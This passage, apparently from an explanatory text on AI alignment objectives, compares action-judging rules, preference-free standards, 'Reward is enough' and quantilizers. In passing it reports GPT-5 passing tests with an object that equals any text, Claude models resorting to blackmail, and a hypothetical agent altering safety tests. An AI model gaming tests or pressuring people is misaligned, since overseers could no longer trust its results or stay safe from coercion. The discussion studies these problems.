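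The drawback is that the agent can't learn a strategy whose value the overseer doesn't see. A chess program trained this way would avoid a brilliant sacrifice if its overseer thought it was a blunder. This may matter little in routine office work, but it would matter much more in research, where people want machines to find things they would not have thought of.

### Judging actions instead of outcomes

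MONA goes part of the way towards judging an agent's actions instead of their results. Marklund and colleagues call objectives that judge actions directly "deontological", and their main example is training a system to imitate human actions. They explain that consequentialist objectives, which judge results, are attractive because a designer could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. A designer who rewards only approved actions has to know which ones to approve.

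A rule against an action is different from a penalty for it in the agent's score. Suppose an agent could alter one safety test today to prevent five other agents from altering tests tomorrow. If its score counts all altered tests, it should alter the one, but if it follows a rule against altering tests, it leaves the test alone. An agent with a flawed measure might do something drastic because it calculates that the benefit outweighs the harm, and an agent that follows such a rule can't use that justification.

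But rules have loopholes too. GPT-5's object that counted as equal to any text didn't break any rule against editing tests. Imitation copies whatever is in the examples, and the Claude models' blackmail seems to have come largely from patterns in the text they first learned from. Judging actions removes the incentive to reach a high-scoring outcome by any means, but the designer still has to choose the rules or examples well.

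### Should good behaviour mean maximising anything?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the more basic objection that maximising expected utility is the wrong standard for both people and machines. Preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, and some values can't be ranked on a single scale.

A person may be unable to rank a career in music against one in medicine. If the two were equal in value to them, a small pay rise in medicine would settle the choice, but often it doesn't. The person therefore has no complete ranking, and so no single utility function to maximise. This needn't be irrational, because they can still avoid foolish sequences of choices, such as giving up a medical job with the pay rise for music, then giving up music for the same medical job without it. A designer who trains a machine with a numerical score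 has to rank every outcome, including outcomes that people can't rank.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should meet standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate these standards. We judge doctors and accountants similarly. We don't expect an accountant to maximise a client's wealth by every available means, and an accountant who commits fraud for a client is a bad accountant even if the client profits.

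Defenders of maximisation can accept all of this and reply that it only describes a better measure. If fraud is unacceptable, the measure should penalise it heavily. They can also cite the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, but it can't settle the argument because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject its axiom that any two options can be ranked. The defenders' first reply is stronger in practice, because developers have to train the system somehow. Once a grader scores how well the system meets the standards of a good assistant, those scores are a performance measure with the usual flaws.

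The best-known case for maximisation is *Reward is enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton. They propose that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence. A squirrel that seeks food needs to see, climb, remember where it buried its nuts and deal with other squirrels, and nobody has to specify a separate goal for each ability.

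Their hypothesis is about where ability comes from, not whether a particular reward captures what people want. If it is true, designers have a reason to keep using rewards, because other methods may produce less capable systems. Flawed rewards would also be more worrying, since a system that develops whatever abilities its reward requires would also develop the abilities needed to exploit a loophole.

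Most of the proposals in this section keep maximisation in some form. A robot in an assistance game maximises expected human satisfaction, and the agent of Liu and colleagues maximises its worst case. The quantilizer is a clearer break, because by design it doesn't always choose the action with the highest expected score. That makes it irrational by the textbook's definition, but it can serve the designer's intended goal better than an agent that maximises the measure. Suppose a full search for the best action has a 1% chance of ending in a loophole that loses the designer 1,000 points, and otherwise gains 4.9. It loses about 5 points on average. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% of actions gains about 2.7 and hits the same loophole at most once in ten thousand choices, so it gains about 2.6 on average.
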